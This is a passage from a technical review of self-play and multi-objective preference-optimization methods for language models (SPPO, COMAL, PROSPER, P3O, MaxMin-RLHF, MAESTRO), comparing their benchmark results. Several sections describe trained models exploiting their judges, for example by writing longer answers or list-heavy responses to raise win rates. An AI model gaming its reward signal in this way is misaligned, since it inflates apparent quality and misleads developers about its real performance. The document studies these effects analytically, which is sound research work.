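| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 | 32.3% |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 | 37.5% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 | 42.7% |

After one round, each method has gained about seven points and they are within about a point of each other, so most of the early improvement does not depend on the loss. SPPO then keeps improving while the other two stall or fall back. The maths scores suggest this difference is real, since they don't depend on a judge's preferences.

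Wu and colleagues attribute SPPO's advantage to its loss. DPO and IPO train only the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which can widen without the preferred response becoming more probable, whereas SPPO sets a target for each response. This explanation does not involve the opponent. Iterative IPO can also find the von Neumann winner in principle, but it had the lowest win rate in the last two rounds.

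Implementation details matter about as much as the method. Snorkel, a public model trained from the same base model and with the same judge through three rounds of iterative DPO, scored 26.4%, four points above Wu and colleagues' own DPO run and only two below SPPO. Without further training, having PairRM pick one of 16 responses from the base model raised the win rate to 22.5%.

SPPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%, a larger gain than on Mistral. The published results include no DPO or IPO run on that model, so it is unknown how much of the gain another loss would have produced with the same fresh data.

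Zhang and colleagues object in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that SPPO needs more than 100 comparisons per response to estimate a win rate to within 0.1. In practice, such precision seems to matter little. Wu and colleagues got a final score of 28.3% when they estimated the win rate from two responses instead of five, although they still used all five to choose the pair.

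Two similar methods are Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO). The theoretical version of Direct Nash Optimization uses win rates against the current policy, but Wu and colleagues point out that the practical version uses the DPO loss in rounds. The practical version also used GPT-4 as the judge and added GPT-4's responses to the training data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of self-play from that of imitating a stronger model. INPO adds a pull towards a fixed reference policy. Its original experiments ran for at most three rounds, and the longer COMAL runs described below are more informative about it.

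### Holding the policy near the reference

SPPO has no penalty for leaving the reference policy, and it gets worse with more training. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) extended it to nine rounds on Mistral-7B and found its best AlpacaEval score, 29.2%, in round three. *RSPO* also added a penalty to SPPO's loss, keeping the same judge and prompts. After three rounds, Mistral-7B scored 35.4% with the penalty and 28.5% without it. The penalty also raised Llama-3-8B's score from 38.8% to 43.7% and Gemma-2-2B's from 50.5% to 51.8%.

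These comparisons isolate the effect of the penalty because both methods use self-play. The baselines do not include iterative DPO with the same penalty, so the experiments do not show whether self-play contributes anything beyond the fresh data. Tang and colleagues also chose the type and strength of the penalty for each base model but ran SPPO with its default settings, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

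Self-play did not always do better than training on fixed data. SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons, scored 32.1%, higher than SPPO after three rounds. RSPO scored higher than both.

The penalty also made responses more varied. This matters because when preferences form a cycle, the von Neumann winner has to mix its answers. Tang and colleagues measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt overlapped. Over three rounds, overlap rose slightly from 0.751 to 0.758 under SPPO, but fell from 0.747 to 0.691 with the usual KL penalty. They suggest that the reference policy already produces several kinds of good answer and that the penalty preserves them.

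Zhang and colleagues report that the optimistic method improves on the strongest baseline by a relative 21.2% with Mistral and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B, again on AlpacaEval. A relative improvement of 21.2% would raise a win rate of 30% to about 36%. The baselines include other self-play algorithms, so the result is evidence for the particular update and doesn't isolate the effect of self-play.

### Eighteen rounds of training

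Liu and colleagues began the COMAL experiments with a preference cycle in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The von Neumann winner chooses A and C with probability 4/11 each and B with probability 3/11. SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO all circled away from it, INPO converged to a different mixture, and only COMAL reached it. These results are compatible with SPO's success on similar problems, because under updates of this kind the average policy approaches the winner even when the latest policy drifts away.

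They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback prompts for 18 rounds, with about 10,000 prompts per round. Two of the Llama runs show the value of fresh data. Ordinary IPO made one pass over the prompts using responses from the base model. Iterative IPO split the same pass into six parts and sampled new responses from the updated model before each. The iterative version won 79% of comparisons with the ordinary one. It also updated its reference policy each round, so the new responses may not account for the whole difference.

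COMAL won 60% of comparisons with iterative IPO and 64% with INPO. INPO lost slightly more often than it won against iterative IPO, so its pull towards a fixed reference gave no advantage here. Both methods degraded quickly after round six on Llama. A stronger penalty stabilised them but limited how much they improved. COMAL used a weak penalty for six rounds and a strong one afterwards, but the other methods did not use this schedule. On Qwen, where every method kept the same weak penalty, COMAL won only 57% to 58% of comparisons.

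The judge in these runs averages the verdicts of two Bradley–Terry reward models, to imitate disagreement between annotators. In general, no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce this average, but the average cannot produce a majority cycle either. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between two responses' scores under the two models. The judge favours the first response when

σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1

Because 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this holds exactly when d₁ + d₂ > 0. The response with the highest total score therefore beats all the others, and a policy that always gives it is a von Neumann winner. The language-model runs test whether training remains stable over many rounds, not whether it can handle cycles.

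### Image models

*Towards General Preference Alignment* compares self-play with online DPO on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Each generator draws eight images for each prompt, and five automatic scorers rank them. Training uses the images with the best and worst average ranks. Each update compares the new policy with a blend of the reference policy and the previous policy. The method becomes DPO on newly generated images if the blend contains only the reference policy, and what the paper calls pure self-play if it contains only the previous policy.

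An even blend worked best. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its images beat the original model's 78.5% of the time, averaged over the scorers, compared with 74.8% for DPO on fresh images. Both methods used the same loss and collected pairs in the same way, so the blend accounts for the gain. The experiment therefore shows that the starting point for each update matters. It does not test the choice of opponent, because both images in a pair come from the current model at every setting.

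### Judges and saved versions

PairRM may favour long answers, and models trained with it can learn to exploit that. When Wu and colleagues compared the final models using PairRM, iterative IPO beat SPPO. But on length-controlled AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, IPO scored more than eight points lower than SPPO. They attribute the reversal to IPO's longer responses.

Liu and colleagues deliberately used the same judge for training and testing, because they wanted to know how well each method optimises a given preference function. That is a fair test of an algorithm, but it doesn't show that the responses are better by any other standard. Their results with GPT-4 as the judge show how much smaller COMAL's advantage over iterative IPO can become:

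| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| COMAL's win rate against iterative IPO, training judge | 60.3% | 56.9% |
| COMAL's lead on AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | +2.9 points | −0.7 points |
| COMAL's lead on Arena-Hard, GPT-4 as judge | −2.5 points | −1.5 points |

Part of the discrepancy may arise because these benchmarks compare each model with one fixed opponent, whereas a von Neumann winner must win at least half the time against any opponent. With the training judge, COMAL beat the original Llama model 90% of the time, while the four main competing methods did so 92% to 94% of the time. Ranking the five methods by these win rates would put COMAL last, even though it beat each of the other four in direct comparisons.

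The image experiments have the same problem with judges, because the five scorers that choose the training pairs also supply the test results.

The choice of which saved version to test can hide the drift that theory predicts. The practical form of SPO returns the version that does best on validation data, so a policy that circles around the winner can still look good if one version happened to be close to it. Liu and colleagues were conservative, testing COMAL after its last round but iterative IPO and INPO at their best. Tang and colleagues likewise used SPPO's best result from nine rounds.

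### One verdict for several qualities

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare responses only on overall quality, so a gain on one quality can hide a loss on another. They cannot show whether a model met a separate minimum on each objective.

Tang and colleagues report that RSPO improved separate scores for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness from ArmoRM, a reward model. This is some evidence that RSPO did not raise its win rate by sacrificing one of these qualities. However, these scores are not win rates against the worst-case opponent, and training used only one preference score from PairRM for each comparison.

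The image experiments show such a hidden loss. On one set of prompts, the SDXL version trained with the even blend beat the original model 77% of the time on average across the five scorers, the highest of any method tested. But it won only 46% of the time on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. DPO on fresh images also fell below half on CLIP, at 47%, so the loss was not specific to self-play.

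## Multi-objective experiments without a trained opponent

An overall win rate can hide losses on individual objectives, so an experiment needs a judge that scores each objective separately. Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment with PROSPER, which computes its opponent by formula. Each prompt had its own checklist, whose items served as the objectives. On the main benchmarks, PROSPER's models beat models trained on a single score per checklist. The published win rates are averages over items, so it is unknown whether PROSPER's models also did better on their weakest checklist items.

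### One score per checklist

The single-score method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset, WildChecklists, pairs 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with checklists written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each instruction, the model read responses of varying quality, listed the ways a response could fail, and gave each item an importance from 0 to 100.

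The checklist for one user's question, about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, includes covering several effects (importance 80) and being concise (75), two criteria that conflict. Every checklist also has a fixed item that requires a direct, relevant answer, because early models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

RLCF samples two responses to each prompt. The 72-billion-parameter model scores both on every item, and the method averages 25 scores per item to reduce noise. When a program can check an item, such as a required keyword, the method includes the program's result in the average. It then uses the importance weights to combine the item scores into one score per response, and DPO trains the learner towards the higher-scoring response. This is scalarisation with weights that differ between prompts but do not change with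 the learner's results.

Viswanathan and colleagues did measure some objectives separately. FollowBench, a benchmark of instructions with up to five added constraints, has a "hard satisfaction rate" that counts a response only if it meets every constraint. They broke this rate down by type of constraint:

| Model | Average | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.4% | 60.0% | 87.3% | 78.1% | 60.0% |
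| Trained with the Skywork reward model | 69.5% | 62.7% | 88.0% | 74.7% | 52.8% |
| Trained with RLCF | 75.3% | 64.0% | 90.7% | 80.0% | 66.4% |

The Skywork model gained a little on format and style but lost seven points on content, while RLCF improved all four. Training with the same 72-billion-parameter judge but no checklist lowered the average to 70.3%. So scoring checklist items separately can help a model meet all its requirements at once, even when the scores are later combined using fixed weights.

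Training with a checklist can only protect the qualities on the list. On the safety questions in RewardBench, a test of reward models, checklist scores ranked the better response higher 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training, a caution that also applies to any other method that uses these checklists.

### PROSPER's scores

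Zhang and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on WildChecklists. They chose Qwen3-14B as the judge because it agreed relatively well with their own judgements. For each pair of responses and each checklist item, it gave ten scores on a five-point scale, five for each order of presentation. In each of the two training rounds, they pooled the response pairs from all prompts and kept those with the largest differences in reward, about 15% in the first round and 17% in the second.

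They also trained two reduced versions of PROSPER:

- PROSPER-JC ("joint check") gives the judge the whole checklist and asks for one score. The opponent is still the reweighted reference policy, but there is only one objective.
- PROSPER-VB ("variational bound") scores the items separately and trains on the worst one, but always compares the learner with the reference policy as it stands. This is PROSPER with an infinitely strong penalty on the opponent.

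The RLCF baseline is a re-implementation that uses PROSPER's least-squares update in place of DPO. GPT-5-mini judged the responses on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. IFEval uses a program to check whether each response follows the instruction, so it needs no judge.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B** base model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.32 | 71.16 |
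| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.24 | 67.83 |
| PROSPER-JC | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.21 | 69.87 |
| PROSPER-VB | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.64 | 73.75 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.61 | 69.50 |
| **3B** base model | 20.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 12.79 | 59.70 |
| RLCF | 22.8 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 11.62 | 58.04 |
| PROSPER-JC | 22.9 | 23.4 | 24.7 | 7.40 | 53.24 |
| PROSPER-VB | 25.1 | 23.6 | 34.8 | 19.99 | 57.30 |
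| PROSPER | 26.0 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 20.94 | 58.78 |

PROSPER scores highest at both sizes on every Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure except length-controlled AlpacaEval at 7B, where JC is slightly ahead. It beats RLCF on AlpacaEval by 14 points at 7B and almost 10 at 3B.

Zhang and colleagues used IFEval and four multiple-choice tests to check whether training had damaged other abilities. Scores for general knowledge, science questions and common sense hardly changed. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, every trained version lost between two and three points at both model sizes. PROSPER's 7B model fell from 68.42 to 65.97. The loss is small, and focusing on the worst item probably didn't cause it, because RLCF's scores fell too. It is another example of a quality declining when no objective represents it.

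### What the reweighted opponent adds

The comparison with VB is the cleaner of the two ablations because both methods score items separately and train on the worst one. The only intended difference is whether the opponent gives extra weight to the reference responses that the learner handles badly.

That extra weight contributes fairly little on the four Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measures. VB, whose learner always plays against the frozen reference, achieves between two thirds and nine tenths of PROSPER's gain over the base model. At 3B, PROSPER leads VB by about one point on each measure. At 7B, it leads by about four points on both AlpacaEval measures, but by 1.6 on Arena-Hard and 0.6 on Arena-Hard with style control.

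This could mean that a stronger opponent is of little use, or that PROSPER's opponent was not very strong because it was built from only two sampled responses per prompt. If the reference policy gives some damaging response 10% of the time, two samples include it only 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), and reweighting cannot select a response that was not sampled. The unpublished β also matters, because a large β would make PROSPER and VB nearly the same method.

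Sampling also affects which item is chosen as the worst. Each item's score rests on four comparisons, pairing two responses from the learner with two from the reference. Repeating the judge's verdicts reduces the judge's noise but not the noise from sampling the responses. When several items have similar true win rates, the one PROSPER trains on depends largely on which responses were sampled.

### What separate objectives add

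JC is harder to interpret because it removes both the judge's separate scores for each item and the training focus on the worst items. A run that kept the separate scores but averaged them with fixed weights would distinguish the two effects.

RLCF resembles that run, but its judge scores each response alone instead of comparing two. Its original results suggest that scoring checklist items separately helps by itself. Viswanathan and colleagues compared RLCF with the same judge giving one overall score without a checklist, and RLCF did better by 3.6 points on Arena-Hard and 3.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Neither method had a weight adversary, so some of PROSPER's lead over JC may come from better scoring rather than from attention to the worst item.

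PROSPER's lead over JC varies by benchmark and model size. At 7B, PROSPER beats JC by five points on Arena-Hard but ties with it on AlpacaEval. At 3B, JC gains almost nothing on AlpacaEval, and its length-controlled score falls from 12.79 to 7.40, while PROSPER's rises to 20.94. Both sizes used the same judge, so a general weakness at reading whole checklists doesn't explain why JC did badly only at 3B. Perhaps the 3B model's responses are harder to judge as a whole, but one bad training run would produce the same pattern.

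At 7B, JC used a single verdict per pair and scored 13.9 points higher than RLCF on AlpacaEval, almost exactly PROSPER's lead over RLCF. Little of PROSPER's advantage there therefore depends on separate objectives. Most of it must come from judging responses in pairs or from comparing the learner with the reference policy.

### How far to trust the differences

*Back to Blackwell* lists one random seed in its training settings, and its score tables have no error bars. With 805 prompts, each AlpacaEval win rate has a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. The gaps between PROSPER and JC on AlpacaEval at 7B, and between PROSPER and VB at 3B, are too small to interpret. PROSPER's 18-point gain over the 7B base model is much too large to be sampling error.

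VB scores higher than PROSPER on IFEval at 7B, 73.75 against 69.50, but this may not be reliable evidence that the reweighted opponent hurts instruction following. PROSPER is ahead at 3B, and Viswanathan and colleagues noticed "moderate variance" on IFEval among their own trained models. They also found that RLCF slightly improved IFEval scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 3.3 points for the released RLCF model.

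Arena-Hard is also not a fully independent test, because Zhang and colleagues used Arena-Hard scores to choose what share of training pairs to keep. They do not describe a separate search for each baseline. If the chosen shares suited PROSPER best, its lead on that benchmark comes partly from tuning.

Style accounts for much of the 7B gain on Arena-Hard. PROSPER leads the base model by 6.8 points on the ordinary score but by only 1.9 after adjustment for length and formatting. JC gains 1.8 points without the adjustment but loses 2.2 with it. At 3B, style accounts for little of PROSPER's gain, since the adjustment only reduces its lead from 5.4 to 5.0 points.

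Correcting for length matters most for the RLCF baseline. The re-implemented model scores 41.4 on AlpacaEval but only 17.24 after the correction, eight points below the model it started from. This suggests that it learned to write longer answers without making them much better. The model that Viswanathan and colleagues released scores 28.08 after the same correction. Zhang and colleagues call the two versions comparable, which is true on Arena-Hard and uncorrected AlpacaEval but not on length-corrected AlpacaEval. PROSPER's length-controlled lead is 20.4 points over the re-implemented model and 9.5 over the released one, which is the fairer figure to quote and still a clear advantage.

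### The weakest item

Neither Arena-Hard nor AlpacaEval tests PROSPER's goal of doing as well as possible on the worst objective. Zhang and colleagues ran a closer test on 500 held-out prompts, in which the training judge compared responses from the 7B models on every checklist item and picked a winner for each. PROSPER won about three quarters of comparisons with the base model and two thirds with RLCF, and it also beat JC and VB.

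These win rates are averages over the items on each checklist and then over prompts. A policy that wins 90% of comparisons on five items and only 5% on a sixth would average about 76%, close to PROSPER's result against the base model. Nothing suggests that PROSPER's models are this uneven, and its training should discourage such unevenness, but the published average can't rule it out. A method that trained only on the average could also reach the same figure.

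For a better test, researchers could use the judge's existing verdicts to find the item on which a model does worst for each prompt, and report the model's win rate on that item. They would have to choose the item using one set of responses and measure the win rate on another, since the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. Comparing PROSPER, VB and a fixed-weight average on this test would show whether focusing on the worst item improves performance on it.

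The checklists may also be an easy test of conflicting objectives, because all the items come from one user's request. Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that a response is acceptable exactly when it passes every item, and for many prompts a single good response will do so. The dyspraxia example shows that items can compete, but most such conflicts are probably milder than those between a dangerous request and a rule against harm. When one response is best on every item, the theory gives no reason to expect self-play to fail.

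### The opponents that were not tested

The baselines do not include ordinary self-play. In PROSPER and both its reduced versions, the learner competes with the reference policy, reweighted or not. An informative comparison would keep the same checklists, judge and update but have the learner play a copy of itself under a fixed-weight average of the checklist items. If that run matched PROSPER, the failure of the minimax theorem would matter little for these prompts.

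The experiments don't include a trained opponent either. Zhang and colleagues set out to avoid one, so it makes sense that their method has none, but without one in the experiments they can't show what PROSPER gives up, for example on responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

Computing time is a weak reason not to train an opponent here. Each round used about 800 processor-hours for judging (50 hours on 16 H100 graphics processors), 32 for generating the responses and 24 for training the policy, so judging took 93% of the total. If a second policy of the same size wrote the rival responses in place of the reference, generating and training would add about 56 processor-hours, or 7%. An opponent that wrote a different answer for each item would need more processor-hours. Memory and unstable training would remain problems, but 7B models are small enough to make the experiment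 practical.

### A judge that turns against the policy

PROSPER takes its judge's verdicts as correct. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, start from the opposite worry, that a preference function learned from limited data will be wrong about unfamiliar responses. They consider every preference function that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and look for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. Without the KL penalties, the problem is

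max over π of min over π′ of min over p of p(π ≻ π′)

where p is one of these plausible preference functions. The extra minimum breaks the symmetry between the players, much as a minimum over objectives does.

In their example, people always prefer A to B, but the data contain no comparisons with C, so C might always beat A or always lose to it. A policy that always answers A has a guaranteed win rate of 0, because the opponent can answer C, which always beats A under the least favourable preference function. The best guaranteed win rate is 1/4, from answering A and C half the time each. This is exactly the earlier conflict between two responses, with two possible preference functions in place of two objectives. The result is strange for a cautious method, since half the policy's answers are C, which nobody has evaluated.

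Gupta and colleagues solve this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover well. In the example, the opponent can then answer only A or B, and "always A" guarantees 1/2. In general, their policy wins at least

1/2 − 2√(κε)

of comparisons with any well-covered rival. Here ε limits how much the plausible preference functions disagree on responses from the data, and κ grows as the covered set includes policies further from the data. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 30%.

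The same restriction would not help a policy that has to satisfy several objectives. It works because plausible judges were fitted to the same verdicts, so they nearly agree about familiar responses. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict completely, even on very familiar responses.

The practical algorithm, P3O, updates both the policy and the preference function. The preference function is trained to lower the policy's win rate, with a penalty for moving away from its original fit. P3O therefore does train an adversary, but one that compares responses instead of generating them. The rival responses come from a running average of the policy's past versions. To make training feasible, Gupta and colleagues replace their objective with an upper bound on it, and raising the bound does not necessarily raise the objective.

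Zhang and colleagues present PROSPER-VB as similar to P3O, but the resemblance is loose because VB keeps both its judge and its opponent fixed. VB's lower scores are therefore weak evidence of how P3O would do on checklists.

Gupta and colleagues compared P3O with Nash-EMA, Munos and colleagues' self-play method, which uses a running average of past policies. Nash-EMA leaves the preference function fixed, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the adversarial judge. Gupta's team trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise online posts and an 8-billion-parameter model to answer requests helpfully, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the final judge. P3O won 66% of comparisons on summaries but only 33% on helpfulness.

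Nash-EMA's helpful answers were 40% to 50% longer than P3O's, and more than half of them were lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked Gemini to judge answers on both helpfulness and conciseness, P3O's win rate against Nash-EMA rose sharply. The better method therefore depends on how much weight the judge gives to brevity, a trade-off that separate scores would show. Gupta and colleagues report length and the share of lists separately, as signs that a policy is exploiting its judge, but they do not report a win rate for each objective. They also model uncertainty about a single human preference, so P3O sets no minimum for helpfulness or conciseness.

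### Several opponents and several reward models

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* reports training a policy against a population of opponents. In the main variant, TD-MNPO, the opponents are earlier versions of the policy. However, as in the image experiments, the current policy generates both responses in each training pair, and the earlier versions serve only as the baseline from which the update measures changes.

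A second version, HT-MNPO, trains three policies together. Each has its own reward model, and its updates start from a blend of the other two policies. Because the reward models disagree, one player's gain is no longer another's loss, and the convergence guarantee disappears. The experiments started from Gemma-2-9B-it and ran for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the benchmark judge:

| Method | Reward model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
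|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 50.15 | 44.97 |
| INPO | ArmoRM | 56.09 | 48.03 |
| TD-MNPO | ArmoRM | 57.27 | 52.26 |
| HT-MNPO | ArmoRM | 57.63 | 50.93 |
| HT-MNPO | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 56.01 | 50.34 |
| HT-MNPO | Athene-RM | 59.64 | 51.17 |

The fairest comparison is between the two ArmoRM rows for the new methods. Using policies with other reward models in place of past versions raised AlpacaEval by 0.4 points, lowered Arena-Hard by 1.3, and raised MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten, from 7.03 to 7.52. The Athene policy has the best AlpacaEval score, but no run uses Athene alone, so the reward model could be the reason.

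HT-MNPO also produces three policies, each trained to score well under a different reward model, but developers need one that scores well under all three. The published tables give each policy's benchmark scores but not its scores under the three reward models. Those nine scores would show whether training alongside the other two policies improved any policy's scores under the reward models it was not trained on.

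## Experiments in which an adversary chooses the objectives' weights

A weight adversary only shifts weight to the objective on which the learner does worst, and writes no responses itself. The main experiments score the learner on each objective with a reward instead of comparing it with a rival, which makes the problem easier than the game with a floor on every objective.

### Raising the weight of the worst objective

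Most weight adversaries score the current policy on each objective, multiply each weight by exp(−η × score), and rescale the weights to add up to one. The policy then trains on the weighted sum of the rewards, and the process repeats.

Suppose objective 1 gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0, and objective 2 does the reverse. A learner that answers A 20% of the time scores 0.2 on objective 1 and 0.8 on objective 2. If the weights start equal and the step size η is 1, the adversary's update puts about 65% of the weight on objective 1. The weighted score is then 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, so a Hedge update with the same step size raises the learner's probability of answering A to 25%.

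| Round | Scores on objectives 1 and 2 | New weight on objective 1 | A's share after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 65% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 75% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.36 and 0.64 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 80% | 65% |

By round 4 the scores are level, but objective 1 still has 80% of the weight because the weights reflect every earlier round. A's share overshoots and peaks at about 80% before the changing weights reduce it. As in self-play on a preference cycle, the average policy approaches the best mixture while the latest policy circles around it.

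A weight adversary did not help in the earlier comparison version of this example, because a learner playing against a copy of itself ties on both objectives. With reward scores, the adversary can see which objective is behind. The minimax theorem also applies again, since the weighted sum is linear in the policy and in the weights. An even mixture therefore guarantees 1/2, whether the learner or the adversary commits first.

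### Majority and minority groups

The early experiments treated groups of people as the objectives. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group. If the annotators' groups are unknown, the algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats. Each round of policy training uses only the reward of the currently worst-off group. *MPO* (2025) relates this to ordinary weighted training by noting that the lowest group reward equals the weighted sum of group rewards under the least favourable weights.

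In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The two groups' preferences barely conflict, since a short, positive review satisfies both.

A larger test used the chat model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups whose preferences GPT-4 simulated. The table gives win rates against the untrained model, again judged by GPT-4. A ratio of 10:1 means that group A supplied ten times as many users as group B.

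| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points on the minority group and does no worse on the majority. Much of the 10:1 model's trouble comes from its reward model, which predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time on the first pair, worse than chance.

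The 1:1 row is probably the fairer comparison, because the simulated users were evenly split by default and the tables give no ratio for MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF's gains over that row for group B are 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 7 points, so these gains could easily be chance. MaxMin-RLHF also adds both a second reward model and an adversary to the baseline. A run that averaged the two reward models with equal weights would separate their effects.

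Another weakness is that MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' average rewards directly. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. Developers therefore have to put the scores on a common scale before they can meaningfully identify the worst-off group.

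### When the prompt names the group

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses no reward model and computes a DPO-style loss for each group. (Its method is abbreviated GRPO, as is an unrelated and better-known reinforcement learning algorithm.) The adversary multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of that group's loss, so groups with a high cumulative loss gain weight. A correction for group size stops small groups from losing influence merely because they have less data. For certain convex losses, averaging the parameters over T rounds gives a worst-group loss within order 1/√T of the best possible, but the published algorithm returns the last policy rather than the average.

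They tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the preferred response was its most popular answer, and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, the version with IPO's squared loss had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. The adversary gave more weight to two groups that the model had handled badly before preference training. If the group numbers follow the order above, these are Egypt and Japan. In that case, scarce data may not explain their difficulty, because Japan had the most questions.

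The groups in this experiment conflict less than they seem to, because the prompt includes the group, so a model can give one answer to a Japanese respondent and another to an Egyptian. Ramesh and colleagues prove that in this case, without limits on the policy, the best policy for the worst group is the same as the best policy for the average. The adversary can therefore help only when the model is limited, by directing training towards the groups on which it does worse. In MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, all groups share one policy that isn't told who is asking, so the adversary chooses a compromise between them.

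### The Pareto front

A developer may want a model that covers the whole Pareto front instead of one compromise between the objectives. A policy is on the front if no other policy scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

Suppose three models score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A weighted sum never selects the middle model, because it always scores 0.5 and one of the outer models scores at least 0.55 at any weights. Ranking the models by their worst objective selects the middle one. But choosing between the outer models by coin flip averages (0.55, 0.55), which dominates the middle model. Developers who can deploy mixtures therefore lose nothing by using weighted sums, although each user of this mixture gets an answer from one of the outer models.

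MAESTRO, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains one model to reach different points on the front according to the weights in its prompt. The adversary controls a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights, and training draws each prompt's weights from it. With two objectives, the distribution has two parameters. At (1, 1), all weightings are equally likely. At (5, 5), most are close to even, and one objective gets more than 80% of the weight about 4% of the time, compared with 59% at (0.5, 0.5).

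Training starts from (1, 1). In each round, the model answers eight prompts with trade-offs from the current distribution. The adversary then updates each parameter by

α_k ← α_k × exp(−η ĝ_k)

where ĝ_k estimates how much the model's average score would rise if α_k rose. The policy next trains on 64 prompts with trade-offs from the new distribution, using ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted reward.

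Suppose a simplified round has two prompts, and the response at weights of 90% and 10% scores 0.4 while the response at even weights scores 0.6. With the default η of 0.1, the parameters move from (1, 1) to about (1.003, 0.992), and the average weight on objective 1 rises from 50% to 50.3%. The step is tiny, but one pass through a dataset of 30,000 prompts allows about 470 of them.

To compute the adversary's scores, MAESTRO replaces each reward with a smoothed version of its rank among the eight responses, because an objective with numerically larger rewards would otherwise dominate. These ranks always average one half on every objective, so the adversary can detect only which trade-offs get worse responses than others in the same batch, not whether the model is doing badly on harmlessness as a whole. Lee and colleagues describe this update as a heuristic, not an exact solution of their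 worst-case problem.

### Results with MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues started every method from Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and used one small reward model per objective. The table shows each method's lowest and average weighted reward across the trade-offs they tested. The first two pairs of objectives use BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, and the last uses summaries of Reddit posts.

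| Method | Harmless–helpful: worst | Average | Humour–helpful: worst | Average | Summary–faithful: worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.976 | 0.349 | 0.995 | −0.274 | 0.329 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 1.124 | 0.665 | 1.232 | −0.184 | 0.645 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | 0.828 | −0.049 | 0.901 | −0.244 | 0.331 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.766 | 0.196 | 0.766 | −0.618 | 0.670 |
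| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.320 | 1.084 | 1.505 | −0.282 | 0.604 |

Both "Soups" methods blend the parameters of separately trained experts. Rewards-in-Context writes target reward values into the prompt, and Panacea trains one model on a fixed distribution of trade-offs.

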